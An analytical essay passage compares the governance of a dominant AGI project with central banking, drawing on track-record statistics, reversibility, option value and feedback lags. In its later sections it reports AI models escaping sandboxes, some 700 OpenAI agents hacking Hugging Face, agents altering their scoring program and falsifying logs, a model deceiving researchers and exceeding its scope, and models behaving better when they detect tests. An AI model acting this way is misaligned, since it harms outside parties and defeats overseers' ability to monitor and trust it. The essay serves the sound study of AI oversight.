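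Suppose the better board for an AGI project causes a catastrophe in 0.1% of its decisions and the worse one in 2%. A decision turns out well 99.9% of the time under the better board and 98% under the worse one, so each good outcome multiplies the odds that the government has the better board by only about 1.02. Starting from even odds, the government needs about 156 good outcomes in a row to reach 20 to 1, which would take more than nineteen years at the FOMC's pace of eight decisions a year. Over 156 decisions, the worse board would have about a 96% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and the better board about a 14% chance. Since the two boards were equally likely at the start, the government would be accepting a 55% chance of catastrophe to find out which one it had.

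Different failure rates would not remove the problem. If both boards were ten times safer, the government would need about 1,575 clean decisions, and the worse board would again have about a 96% chance of failing during them. A clean record favours the better board by 20 to 1 only if that board is 20 times as likely to produce it. Whatever the failure rates, the worse board therefore has at most a 5% chance of producing such a record and at least a 95% chance of failing.

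The calculation assumes that decisions are independent, that each board's error rate stays constant, that the government knows both possible rates, and that it notices a catastrophe at once. It also assumes that a board behaves the same whether or not anyone is judging it. Barro's uncommitted policymaker violates this last assumption, and the odds do not change in the first six periods of his term.

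Near misses can greatly shorten the wait. For example, a monitor might catch a model trying to copy itself out of the laboratory. Suppose that each decision ends in a catastrophe, a near miss or neither, and that near misses follow 1% of the better board's decisions and 20% of the worse board's. The government then needs only about 13 decisions that end in neither. If the first decision ended in a near miss, the odds would be 20 to 1 that the government had the worse board. If it replaced the board at the first near miss, the worse board would have about a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe before then.

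The government would also dismiss the better board about 12% of the time because of bad luck. Rogoff describes a similar problem in a model by Matthew Canzoneri. The public cannot tell whether high inflation came from cheating or an honest forecasting mistake, and it has to punish the central bank either way, because otherwise the bank would cheat. An AGI project might respond to such punishment by looking less hard for near misses. A project with excellent monitoring would also find more near misses than one with poor monitoring, so it might look worse even when it was safer. Outsiders would have to do at least some of the counting, and they would need to know how hard the project had looked.

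### Whether the critical decision comes only once

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the most important test will happen only once. Developers can learn from failures while AI systems are too weak to defeat humanity, but the first time a system is strong enough, its design has to work, because a failure would leave nobody alive to correct it. Soares had earlier written in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that developers would have to trust a theory for at least some parts of a system's design, and that it would have to work on "the first high-stakes real-world attempt".

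In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to find and fix what goes wrong. OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable models so that the company and the public can learn from each one. If this gradual view is right, outsiders would have many chances to see how an AGI board behaves and to correct it.

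In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a first critical try as the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He points out that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it contains no poison, but it almost certainly contains none. People also sometimes do difficult things correctly the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real thing. Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing itself. Carlsmith's central worry is that developers may be unable to practise in this way with AI.

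He also doubts that a critical try has to involve one system that could take over the world by itself, as people usually imagine. He thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. But they would probably need help from other powerful AI systems, which might be able to take over together even if none could alone. A dominant AGI project would make the rest of the world relatively weaker, because most of the strongest systems would belong to one organisation and might share the same flaws. The case for expecting a critical try is therefore stronger for such a project than for an industry with many rivals.

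Carlsmith notes that nobody would necessarily know when a critical try was happening, and that others could follow it. This makes it harder for a board to behave well only until the last moment, and for a legislature to watch the decision made then more closely than the rest.

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that their "first try" would be the last of many if developers build a series of increasingly capable systems before any of them could defeat humanity. Developers could learn a great deal from that practice, but the lessons might not apply to the first system able to get away with something the earlier ones could not.

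### The record of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, new frontier models came out within weeks of each other. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a new leading model. After two years like these, it looks much less plausible that a project would build AGI in a single step and make one fateful decision about it. A dominant project that produced ten models a year and made the six main decisions about each would make 60 decisions a year and reach 156 in less than three years.

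But 60 decisions a year would not give 60 independent observations. Successive models share training methods, safeguards and often staff, so an unnoticed flaw in one may be present in the next five. Many of the decisions would also be too minor to cause a catastrophe whichever board made them. Counting these as successes would make the record look far stronger than it was.

The period also produced near misses. Anthropic paused training after Claude took unauthorised actions, which is an example of gradual learning. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as support for their view. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of it, because they expect developers to learn from weak systems but doubt those lessons will be enough for strong ones. The release record is therefore evidence against the idea of a single decision about AGI, but it doesn't settle whether one decision in a long series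 will be far more dangerous than the rest.

Good conduct with weaker systems might not last, because the temptation could grow faster than the penalty for giving in to it. In a version of Barro and Gordon's model where the benefit of surprise inflation varies, the bank accepts painfully low inflation in ordinary times so that people will trust it, then gives up some of that trust by creating surprise inflation in an emergency such as a war. For a central bank this can be the best available policy. But an AGI board that was strict about minor models and made an exception for the most powerful one, perhaps because a rival seemed close, would fail on the most important decision.

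A sincere board could fail too, because the risk of a decision depends on the system as well as the people. If the board's experts can understand and contain today's models, they may approve them safely a hundred times. The same experts following the same procedure might make mistakes much more often with a model that was better than they were at finding weaknesses in its containment. Carlsmith also mentions the possibility that AI systems will work against attempts to learn about their motives. A system that behaved well only because it was too weak to succeed at anything else would resemble Barro's uncommitted policymaker, and its clean record would be just as uninformative.

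A good record on weaker models is still useful because it can show that a board reads the evidence, reports its mistakes and refuses some requests. A board that did none of these things with weaker models would be unlikely to start with a dangerous one. But overseers should give the record less weight after each large increase in capability, and they should be slow to relax. In Gieczewski and Li's model, voters do best by becoming more lenient over time, but every term of office presents the same kind of problem. An AGI board's later decisions would probably be more dangerous than its earlier ones, which is a reason for its overseers to become stricter.

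## Reversibility: which decisions can be undone

Overseers gain little by learning from a board's mistakes if nobody can correct them. A central bank can usually correct a mistake on interest rates. An irreversible decision is one whose main effects nobody can undo without unacceptable sacrifices. A dominant AGI project would make some irreversible decisions and many others that it could reverse within a day, and its board would need to know in advance which were which.

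### The European Central Bank in 2011

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. On 7 April 2011 it raised its main rate from 1% to 1.25%, the first rise in almost three years, and in July it raised the rate again to 1.5%. According to The Star's *The European Central Bank should get over itself* (2017), central banks were keen to return rates to normal after the financial crisis. Central Bank News (2011) puts June inflation at 2.7%, above the ECB's target of just under 2%, so the rises were at least consistent with its goal.

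Then the euro area's financial crisis got worse. On 3 November the ECB cut the rate to 1.25%, although inflation was still high. Agence Europe's *ecb creates surprise by lowering key interest rates* took this to mean that the crisis now worried the central bankers more than inflation did. In *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, Draghi and Constâncio (2011) announced another quarter-point cut on 8 December, which brought the rate back to 1%. The ECB had undone both rises within eight months of making the first.

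Reversing the interest rate rises did not return the economy to its earlier state. If a firm closed in October because it could no longer afford its loans, it did not reopen in December. Some people who lose their jobs in a downturn stay out of work long enough to lose their skills. The two rises were small, and the wider crisis did far more damage, so the rises probably did only modest lasting harm. The ECB could stop adding to that harm before the total became very large, but even this standard example of a reversible decision was only partly reversible.

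### Small steps

A central bank can also limit its mistakes by changing policy a little at a time. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) gives the classic argument for doing so when policymakers are unsure how large an effect their policy will have.

Suppose a bank wants to lower inflation by an amount g, and raises its interest rate by r. Each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by b, but the bank does not know b exactly. It knows only that b has an average of m and a standard deviation of s. If the bank wants to make its average squared miss as small as possible, it has to minimise:

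average of (g − br)² = (g − mr)² + s²r²

The first term is the miss the bank expects. The second is the extra uncertainty that the bank creates by acting, and it quadruples when the step doubles. The best rise is:

r = gm/(m² + s²)

If a central bank wants to lower inflation by 1 point and is certain that each one-point rate rise lowers it by 0.5 points, it would raise its rate by 2 points. If 0.5 points is only the average effect, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the best rise is 1.6 points. The bank then expects to fall 0.2 points short, but it runs a smaller risk of a large miss. Mario Draghi, a former president of the ECB, explained this caution by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps".

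Economists disagree about how far to take this advice. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) points out that Brainard's argument covers uncertainty about the policy instrument but not about the economy, such as how long a burst of inflation will last. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, add that caution looks right to a central bank only if it takes people's expectations as given. If people know the bank will respond weakly, they expect more inflation, which makes the bank's task harder. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, likewise says later research has found that gradualism is not a universal rule.

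The first difficulty for an AGI project is that some steps have no small version. The project can give a new model to 50 engineers before giving it to 5,000, but it cannot publish a model's weights gradually. Brainard also assumes that harm grows smoothly with the size of the step. If a model becomes able to escape its containment at some unknown level of capability, a project that advances slowly will still cross that level, and the harm may be just as large. Small steps then help only if they give the project time to notice warning signs. Finally, a central bank in Brainard's model adds no uncertainty by doing nothing, but an AGI project with a close rival cannot assume that inaction is safe.

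### What waiting is worth

When a step has no small version, a board can still decide when to take it. Option value is what a decision-maker gains by waiting for information before taking an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry did so separately that year. Arrow and Fisher considered building on wild land, which a government can postpone but not undo. They showed that irreversibility makes waiting more attractive even to someone who does not mind risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm may do well to postpone a factory that it expects to be profitable, because it might learn next year that the factory would lose money.

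Suppose an AGI project has a system that is safe with probability 0.9. If the system is safe, deploying it yields 100. If it is unsafe, deploying it does permanent harm worth 500. The value of deploying it now is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

The board could instead wait for a perfect test, which would reduce the payoff by 5. It would then deploy the system only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 90 − 5 = 85. A board that asked only whether deployment was worthwhile on average would deploy immediately and end up, on average, 45 worse off than if it had waited.

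Now suppose the board could reverse the harm from an unsafe system at a loss of 20. Deploying now would be worth 90 − 2 = 88, which is better than waiting. The probability that the system is unsafe hasn't changed, so the right decision is different only because the harm can now be reversed at a small loss.

No real test is perfect. If the test catches 80% of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, the project still has a 2% chance of deploying an unsafe system, and waiting is worth 80 before the board subtracts the losses from delay. Waiting is therefore not worthwhile if those losses exceed 40.

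The risk that a rival deploys first changes the answer more. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this happening while the project waits, and the rival's system is as likely to be unsafe as the project's own. If the rival's system is safe, the project gains nothing from it. If it is unsafe, the project suffers the full harm. Being beaten is then worth −50, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 50 = 54. Waiting is therefore better than deploying immediately only if the losses from delay are below 14.

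| Case | Deploy now | Wait, before subtracting its cost | Cost at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm, perfect test | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Permanent harm, test catches 80% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| The same, with a 20% chance that a rival deploys first | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| Reversible harm, perfect test | 88 | 90 | 2 |

The rival's row rests on two questionable assumptions: that the project's own deployment would stop the rival, and that the board values a safe system's benefits only if the project builds it. If the rival might deploy an unsafe system anyway, that danger counts equally against both choices, and waiting is better as long as the loss from waiting is below 24. If the board also values a safe system's benefits whoever builds it, as an international project might, the limit in the original case rises to 32. A board that mentions a rival should therefore also say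 what it expects the rival to do if the project deploys first.

The length of the delay matters too. With the 80% test, suppose that each month of waiting reduces the payoff by 2 and adds two percentage points to the chance that the rival deploys first. Delay is then worthwhile for almost nine months. Dominance is an advantage here, because for a project with a longer lead, where each month adds only half a point, delay is worthwhile for about fifteen months.

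But waiting is worthless if the board learns nothing from it. In the example without a rival, a test is worth 50 multiplied by the share of unsafe systems it catches, so a test that caught one in five would be worth only 10. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably determine a model's potential dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on dangerously with official approval (Common Dreams, 2026).

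The figure of 500 is also arbitrary. If the harm were 1,000, deploying without a test would be worse than never deploying. If it were more than 4,500, the project should not deploy even a system that had passed the 80% test. People who put a very high value on avoiding human extinction will reach this last conclusion for any test with a realistic error rate. People who put a high value on the benefits will disagree, and the calculation cannot show who is right.

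Waiting can also do permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A board should count such deaths when deciding whether to wait.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have built formal models of this choice for AI, and they disagree about how people find out whether the technology is harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity in many parts of the economy but may also cause great damage, a risk society learns about over time. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster as time passes without the damage appearing.

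Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the damage from a technology would be large and would grow in proportion to its productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Greater capability increases the harm from an unsafe system as well as the benefits of a safe one. This goes against the common argument that the faster AI improves, the more a country loses by holding back. They also find that firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. Their example is disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform.

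*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes that people learn about AI's harms only by using it. Under that assumption, delay teaches them nothing, while faster adoption brings the benefits sooner and reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger still if society can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to judge without real use. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

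Each model probably fits different decisions. No laboratory test will show how an AI tutor affects a generation of pupils, so a board that waited for an answer might wait forever. But a project can test whether an AI system tries to escape a closed environment before releasing it to the public, and a trial in the outside world would risk the very harm the board wanted to learn about. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for limited access to systems the project can switch off, and weakest for harms that would leave nobody able to use the lesson.

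### Sorting the decisions

The table lists a project's main decisions roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The order could change with the circumstances, especially for military use.

| Decision | What the board can do later | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training or shelve a release | Resume training or release the model | Progress that rivals made in the meantime |
| Start a training run | Stop the run or delete the model | Theft of a copy |
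| Give the public hosted access | Restrict or end access | What users have already done with the model |
| Use a model internally | Withdraw it from staff | Copies that escaped, or changes to code that nobody noticed |
| Let the armed forces use a model | Withdraw it, if the project still controls it | Attacks already made and other states' reactions |
| Let a model lead AI research | Delete its successor | Knowledge gained and flaws passed on unnoticed |
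| Publish the weights | Keep later versions private | Every copy that someone has downloaded |

With hosted access, the model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can add a restriction in an afternoon or cut everyone off, and the order that suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026 relied on this control. Access becomes harder to withdraw as people depend on it more. If hospitals had reorganised their work around a model, a board that wanted to switch it off would have to weigh the harm to patients against the danger it had found.

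### The pauses of 2026

AI companies made several decisions in 2026 that were more reversible. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September OpenAI paused training again because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

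OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the earlier model had not been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI says that documents made by the new model follow users' directions more closely, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that the model no longer exceeds its authority.

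Shelving the release therefore delayed OpenAI's next Astra model by a month or two. If the company had released GPT-6.1 and found the problem afterwards, it could have withdrawn the model, but that would not have undone what the model had already done on customers' computers. A short delay seems a small sacrifice for keeping the option to release later, at least if OpenAI used the time to find out what was wrong.

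Anthropic chose a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, that smaller-scale research continued, and that the company would wait longer if its security was still not good enough in January. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

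A company can end a pause at any time, but it may not recover the lead it lost during the pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

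The same freedom to resume makes a pause weak evidence of commitment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The blog accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Still, reversibility is mostly an advantage for a board, which can stop on weak evidence, investigate, and start again if nothing was wrong.

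### Weights, copies and successors

Once a project has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and anyone with some skill can train it further to remove its safeguards. The project can ask people to delete their copies but cannot force them to. Supporters of open weights see this permanence as an advantage because it protects users from a company or government that might later take the model away. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, also describes a letter in which 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, warned that closed models are not inherently safe because people can breach or misuse them. Both points may be right for today's models, but publication is still irreversible. A project that is unsure can keep the weights private for six months and publish them afterwards.

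Theft has the same result without any decision to publish. A board might approve a training run thinking it could stop the run at any time, when the run would create a model that a foreign intelligence service could copy in a night. The project should therefore improve security before the run begins. Anthropic's delay followed this logic, and the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their weights harder to steal. A model that copied itself to outside computers would pose a similar problem, and the project might not even know how many copies there were.

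AI-led research is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. If a model helps to build its successor and the board becomes worried, the project can delete the successor, but this works only if someone notices the problem while the successor is still contained. Lifland and colleagues fear that a model could sabotage the research or give its successor its own aims instead of the ones its developers wanted. If it passed on its aims, deleting the first model would achieve little, because the successor would still have them and might pass them on too.

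Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei calls this an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it is far too short. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, which he considers optimistic, the delays would add only 84 days. His objection is fair if the purpose is to slow progress. If the purpose is to inspect each model before it can influence the next, two weeks must be long enough to find a hidden flaw, and nobody has shown that it is.

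A project could make this kind of decision easier to undo by keeping a copy of the last model it trusted, along with a record of what each later model had contributed, so that it could start again from that copy. But it would lose more work with each generation it had to undo. If each generation took four months and the project discovered the flaw after three generations, it would have to discard a year of work, and the board would have a strong motive to decide that the flaw was harmless.

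## Feedback: how soon and how clearly mistakes show

The sooner a project finds a hidden flaw, the less work it loses. The feedback lag is the time between a decision and clear evidence of whether it was right. A central bank gets price figures every month but usually waits a year or two to see the full effect of a decision. An AI company can test a new model the day it finishes training, but the central bank has the advantages of public data, outside forecasters who use the same data, and usually enough time to correct a mistake.

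### How long a central bank waits

When the Fed raises interest rates, a company that is halfway through building a factory will often finish it anyway. Bostic (2022), then president of the Atlanta Fed, uses this example in *On Long and Variable Lags in Monetary Policy* to explain why policy works slowly. The higher rate discourages the company from building another factory, and it affects prices later still, because many firms change their prices only occasionally. He says higher rates can take 18 months to two years or more to make a real difference to inflation.

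Economists disagree about how long monetary policy takes to affect inflation. According to Marketplace's *Milton Friedman's "long and variable lag," explained* (2023), Friedman wrote in 1972 that the full effect could take up to two years, but modern economists have found much shorter lags. One reason is that the Fed now signals its plans, so financial markets react before it acts. By contrast, Aruoba and Drechsel (2024) estimate in *The Long and Variable Lags of Monetary Policy* that US consumer prices do not fall significantly until more than three years after a rate rise.

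The Atlanta Fed (2022) explains that a change in monetary policy affects output first and inflation much later. That delay would reward the overstimulation before elections that Caputo feared, because the extra jobs could come before the vote and the extra inflation after it.

Since the Fed cannot wait for results, it sets rates using forecasts and early signs. In 2022 Bostic was watching housing, which responds quickly to interest rates. Investment in homes fell at an annual rate of more than 25% that summer, while inflation was still high. But forecasts are imprecise. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2022) puts the typical error in forecasts of the next year's consumer price inflation at 1.3 percentage points, which is large when the target is 2%. With eight meetings a year and a lag of 18 months to two years, the committee meets another 12 to 16 times before it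 sees the full effect of a decision.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In September 2021 the median Fed official expected inflation of 4.2% that year and 2.2% the next. In December the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) gave median forecasts of 5.3% for 2021 and 2.6% for 2022, with about a 70% chance that inflation in 2022 would fall between 1.7% and 3.5%. All 18 officials thought inflation was harder to predict than usual, and 15 thought it was more likely to exceed their forecasts than to fall short. Inflation in 2022 was nearly 6%.

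Anyone could see part of the problem at the time. On the day of the December forecasts, the economics blog Calculated Risk (2021) pointed out that prices had risen 5.0% in the year to October. The dispute was over whether inflation would fade as supply chains recovered from the pandemic, and one more monthly figure could not settle that. In his speech *Monetary Policy and the Fed’s Framework Review*, Jerome Powell (2025), who chaired the Fed at the time, says that until the end of 2021 the Fed, like most other central banks and private analysts, expected inflation to subside fairly quickly without a sharp rise in rates.

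Outside forecasters often make the same mistake as the central bank, so they offer less protection than they seem to. But some economists, including Lawrence Summers, had warned of high inflation in early 2021, and they could argue their case with the same statistics the Fed used. Outsiders could also check the Fed's arithmetic. AIER, an economic research institute, calculated that Fed officials' December forecasts implied prices 9.4% higher in January 2023 than three years earlier. Their March 2022 forecasts implied a rise of 11.8%.

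In December 2021 the Fed decided to wind down its bond purchases faster, and Fortune (2021) reported that officials expected three rate rises of a quarter point each in 2022. Their forecast for the rate at the end of 2022 was 0.9%. They began raising it in March 2022, and by November they had raised it six times, to between 3.75% and 4%. Altogether the rate rose by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months.

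Powell says these rises, together with the recovery of supply chains, helped bring inflation down without the painful increase in unemployment that followed earlier attempts. It is still hard to say how much the rate rises contributed. Inflation had fallen a long way by the end of 2023, less than two years after the first rise. If Aruoba and Drechsel are right about the lag, much of that fall came too soon for higher rates to have caused it.

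The Fed took longer to revise its strategy than its interest rate. In 2020 it said that after long periods of inflation below 2%, it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a while. It dropped this approach in 2025, and Powell said the inflation of 2021 had been neither intentional nor moderate. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* notes that two former Fed staff economists, Brian Sack and William English, had urged the change. Mint's *Five takeaways from Kevin Warsh's first meeting as Fed chairman* reports that the new task forces under Warsh, Powell's successor, will also look at inflation and data sources.

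Even a long record can be hard to interpret. Mint's *Warsh’s old forecasts show how he formed his views on inflation* looks at forecasts Warsh made as a Fed governor between 2007 and 2011, when he worried more about inflation than his colleagues. Inflation then stayed low for most of a decade before it surged. Warsh may have understood the economy better than his colleagues, or he may have been wrong and a pandemic later happened to produce the inflation he feared.

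Some of the Fed's ways of noticing and correcting errors may weaken. Business Today's *US Fed holds interest rates steady* reports that the committee will devote one of its eight meetings to strategy in 2027 and two in 2028, when six will be left for setting rates. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks the published interest rate forecasts are probably more trouble than they are worth. They have been inaccurate, but a missed forecast can reveal a misjudgment well before the policy has visibly failed.

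### The politician and the judge

Slow feedback affects who should make a decision as well as how to make it. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) compares officials who have to win re-election with officials who do not. The paper calls the second group "judges", including other appointed officials whose jobs do not depend on their decisions.

In their model, an official chooses between two policies in each of two terms. The public thinks one policy is probably right. The official knows which one is right, but might not share the public's aims. A politician faces an election between the two decisions, while a judge stays in office for both. The public may or may not learn before the election whether the first decision was right.

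Suppose the policy that the public favours is right 60% of the time, and 70% of officials share the public's aims. Suppose also that officials value keeping their jobs twice as much as getting their way on the first decision. Maskin and Tirole's formulas then give these results:

| Who decides | Chance that the public learns the truth before the election | Average number of right decisions out of two |
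|---|---|---|
| The public | Makes no difference | 1.20 |
| A judge | Makes no difference | 1.40 |
| A politician | 0% | 1.30 |
| A politician | 40% | 1.53 |
| A politician | More than 50% | 1.70 |

Without feedback, voters can judge a decision only by whether they liked it. Every politician therefore chooses the popular policy first, even those who know it is wrong. Judges do better because 70% of them choose the right policy. But if voters will probably learn in time which policy was right, even politicians with other aims make the right first decision to keep their jobs.

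Slow feedback is one of three conditions that favour unaccountable officials. Another is a poorly informed public. If the public's preferred policy were right 80% of the time, the public would do better to decide for itself than to leave the decision to a judge. The third is that the right answer takes a lot of work to find. A politician who would lose office for acting on an unpopular answer has less reason to look for it, and may pay for opinion polls instead.

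All three conditions fit monetary policy fairly well and would often fit decisions about AGI. But the officials in the model know which policy is right, whereas experts on an AGI board might not know whether a system was safe. If they were hardly better at judging this than anyone else, the model would give little reason to insulate them.

Maskin and Tirole also conclude that unaccountable officials should have less discretion than accountable ones. They add a third option of keeping the status quo. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the public should let a judge act only if the status quo is worth less than 0.70. For a politician who does not simply follow public opinion, the limit is about 0.72. The politician gets slightly more discretion because voters learn something from the first decision and can replace the politician before the second.

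One argument for having elected officials make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, is that a politician who cares about a place in history is less likely to choose a policy just to keep the job. The politician's first decision is then no better than an unelected judge's, and the only advantage is that voters can choose someone else next time. This argument is weak for a decision about AGI that might leave nobody able to choose again.

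The size of the possible harm is a better reason to limit an AGI board's powers. Suppose a right decision were worth 1 and a wrong one −10 instead of 0. An official who was right 95% of the time would average only 0.45, and the public should keep the status quo if the status quo was worth more than 0.45. Slow feedback strengthens this argument, because a bad board could make many more decisions before anyone noticed.

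So slow feedback can justify protecting a board's members from dismissal over particular decisions, but it also weakens the case for giving them wide powers. For example, a legislature could let an insulated board decide whether a project had tested a model adequately, and leave military use and alignment targets to elected officials. It could also try to speed up feedback. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent evaluators, such as the office that audits the US government for Congress. In their example, raising the chance of timely feedback from zero to 40% is enough to make politicians better than judges. Good evaluators might therefore reduce the need to insulate the board, provided that someone can act on what they find.

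### The OpenAI incident of May to July 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), but OpenAI says the agents found ways to get both. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), relying on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN set up, reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

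By July the agents were attacking another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after an internal alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

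The scale of the attack took longer to discover. People first believed that one or two agents were involved. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside investigation by METR, an AI research institute, found about 700. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says that METR had agreed to answer a specific set of questions and was not looking for the root cause.

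Two months is a short lag by the standards of monetary policy. The evidence was also unusually detailed, because investigators could read the agents' messages to one another. An AI company can also repeat a test thousands of times with one thing changed, whereas economists cannot rerun 2021 with a higher interest rate.

However, hundreds of agents could do a great deal in those two months, and the attack came to light partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Other harms might have no such victim, or one who noticed nothing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the records but had not known to look for these cases.

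The harm can also be sudden. Higher interest rates usually affect housing before they affect inflation, which gives the Fed an early sign that its policy is working. A dangerous model might cause serious damage without any comparable early sign. OpenAI's case did have warning signs, but they were useful only to someone who understood them.

### When models can recognise a test

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents at OpenAI altered the program that scored their work and falsified their own activity logs. Economists may measure inflation badly, but central banks don't have to guard against deliberate deception by the thing being measured.

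A model could mislead its developers more simply by behaving well whenever it suspected a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

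Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models were less likely to break rules secretly when they believed they were being tested. Good test results may therefore exaggerate how well a model will behave in use, though this does not prove that the models had a long-term plan to deceive anyone. Developers can make tests more realistic, but they have to keep improving them as models get better at recognising tests.

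Measuring what models can do has become harder too. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it said that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours, just as the strongest models were reaching that level. A board might therefore know that a new model was very capable but not whether it was slightly or vastly better than the last one. Central banks don't have this problem with inflation, because a price index works about as well at 8% as at 2%.

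### Time to build and time to check

A project can tolerate a long feedback lag if it waits for the results before its next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. They use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that a company carries into its next model.

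Suppose a project finishes a new model every three months and its one checking team needs four months per model. The team finishes checking the first model a month after the second is ready, and it can't start on the second until then, so the delay grows with each model. It finishes checking the eighth model 11 months after that model was ready. A second team would stop the delay from growing, but the project would still finish each model a month before it had the full results for the previous one.

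A team that checks for longer may still find nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a review's length does not determine its quality, and they see no natural point at which the ratio of the two times becomes dangerous. A company could also make the figures look better by starting the first clock late or by asking the reviewers easy questions. They therefore want someone outside the company to run both clocks and decide what counts as a complete review.

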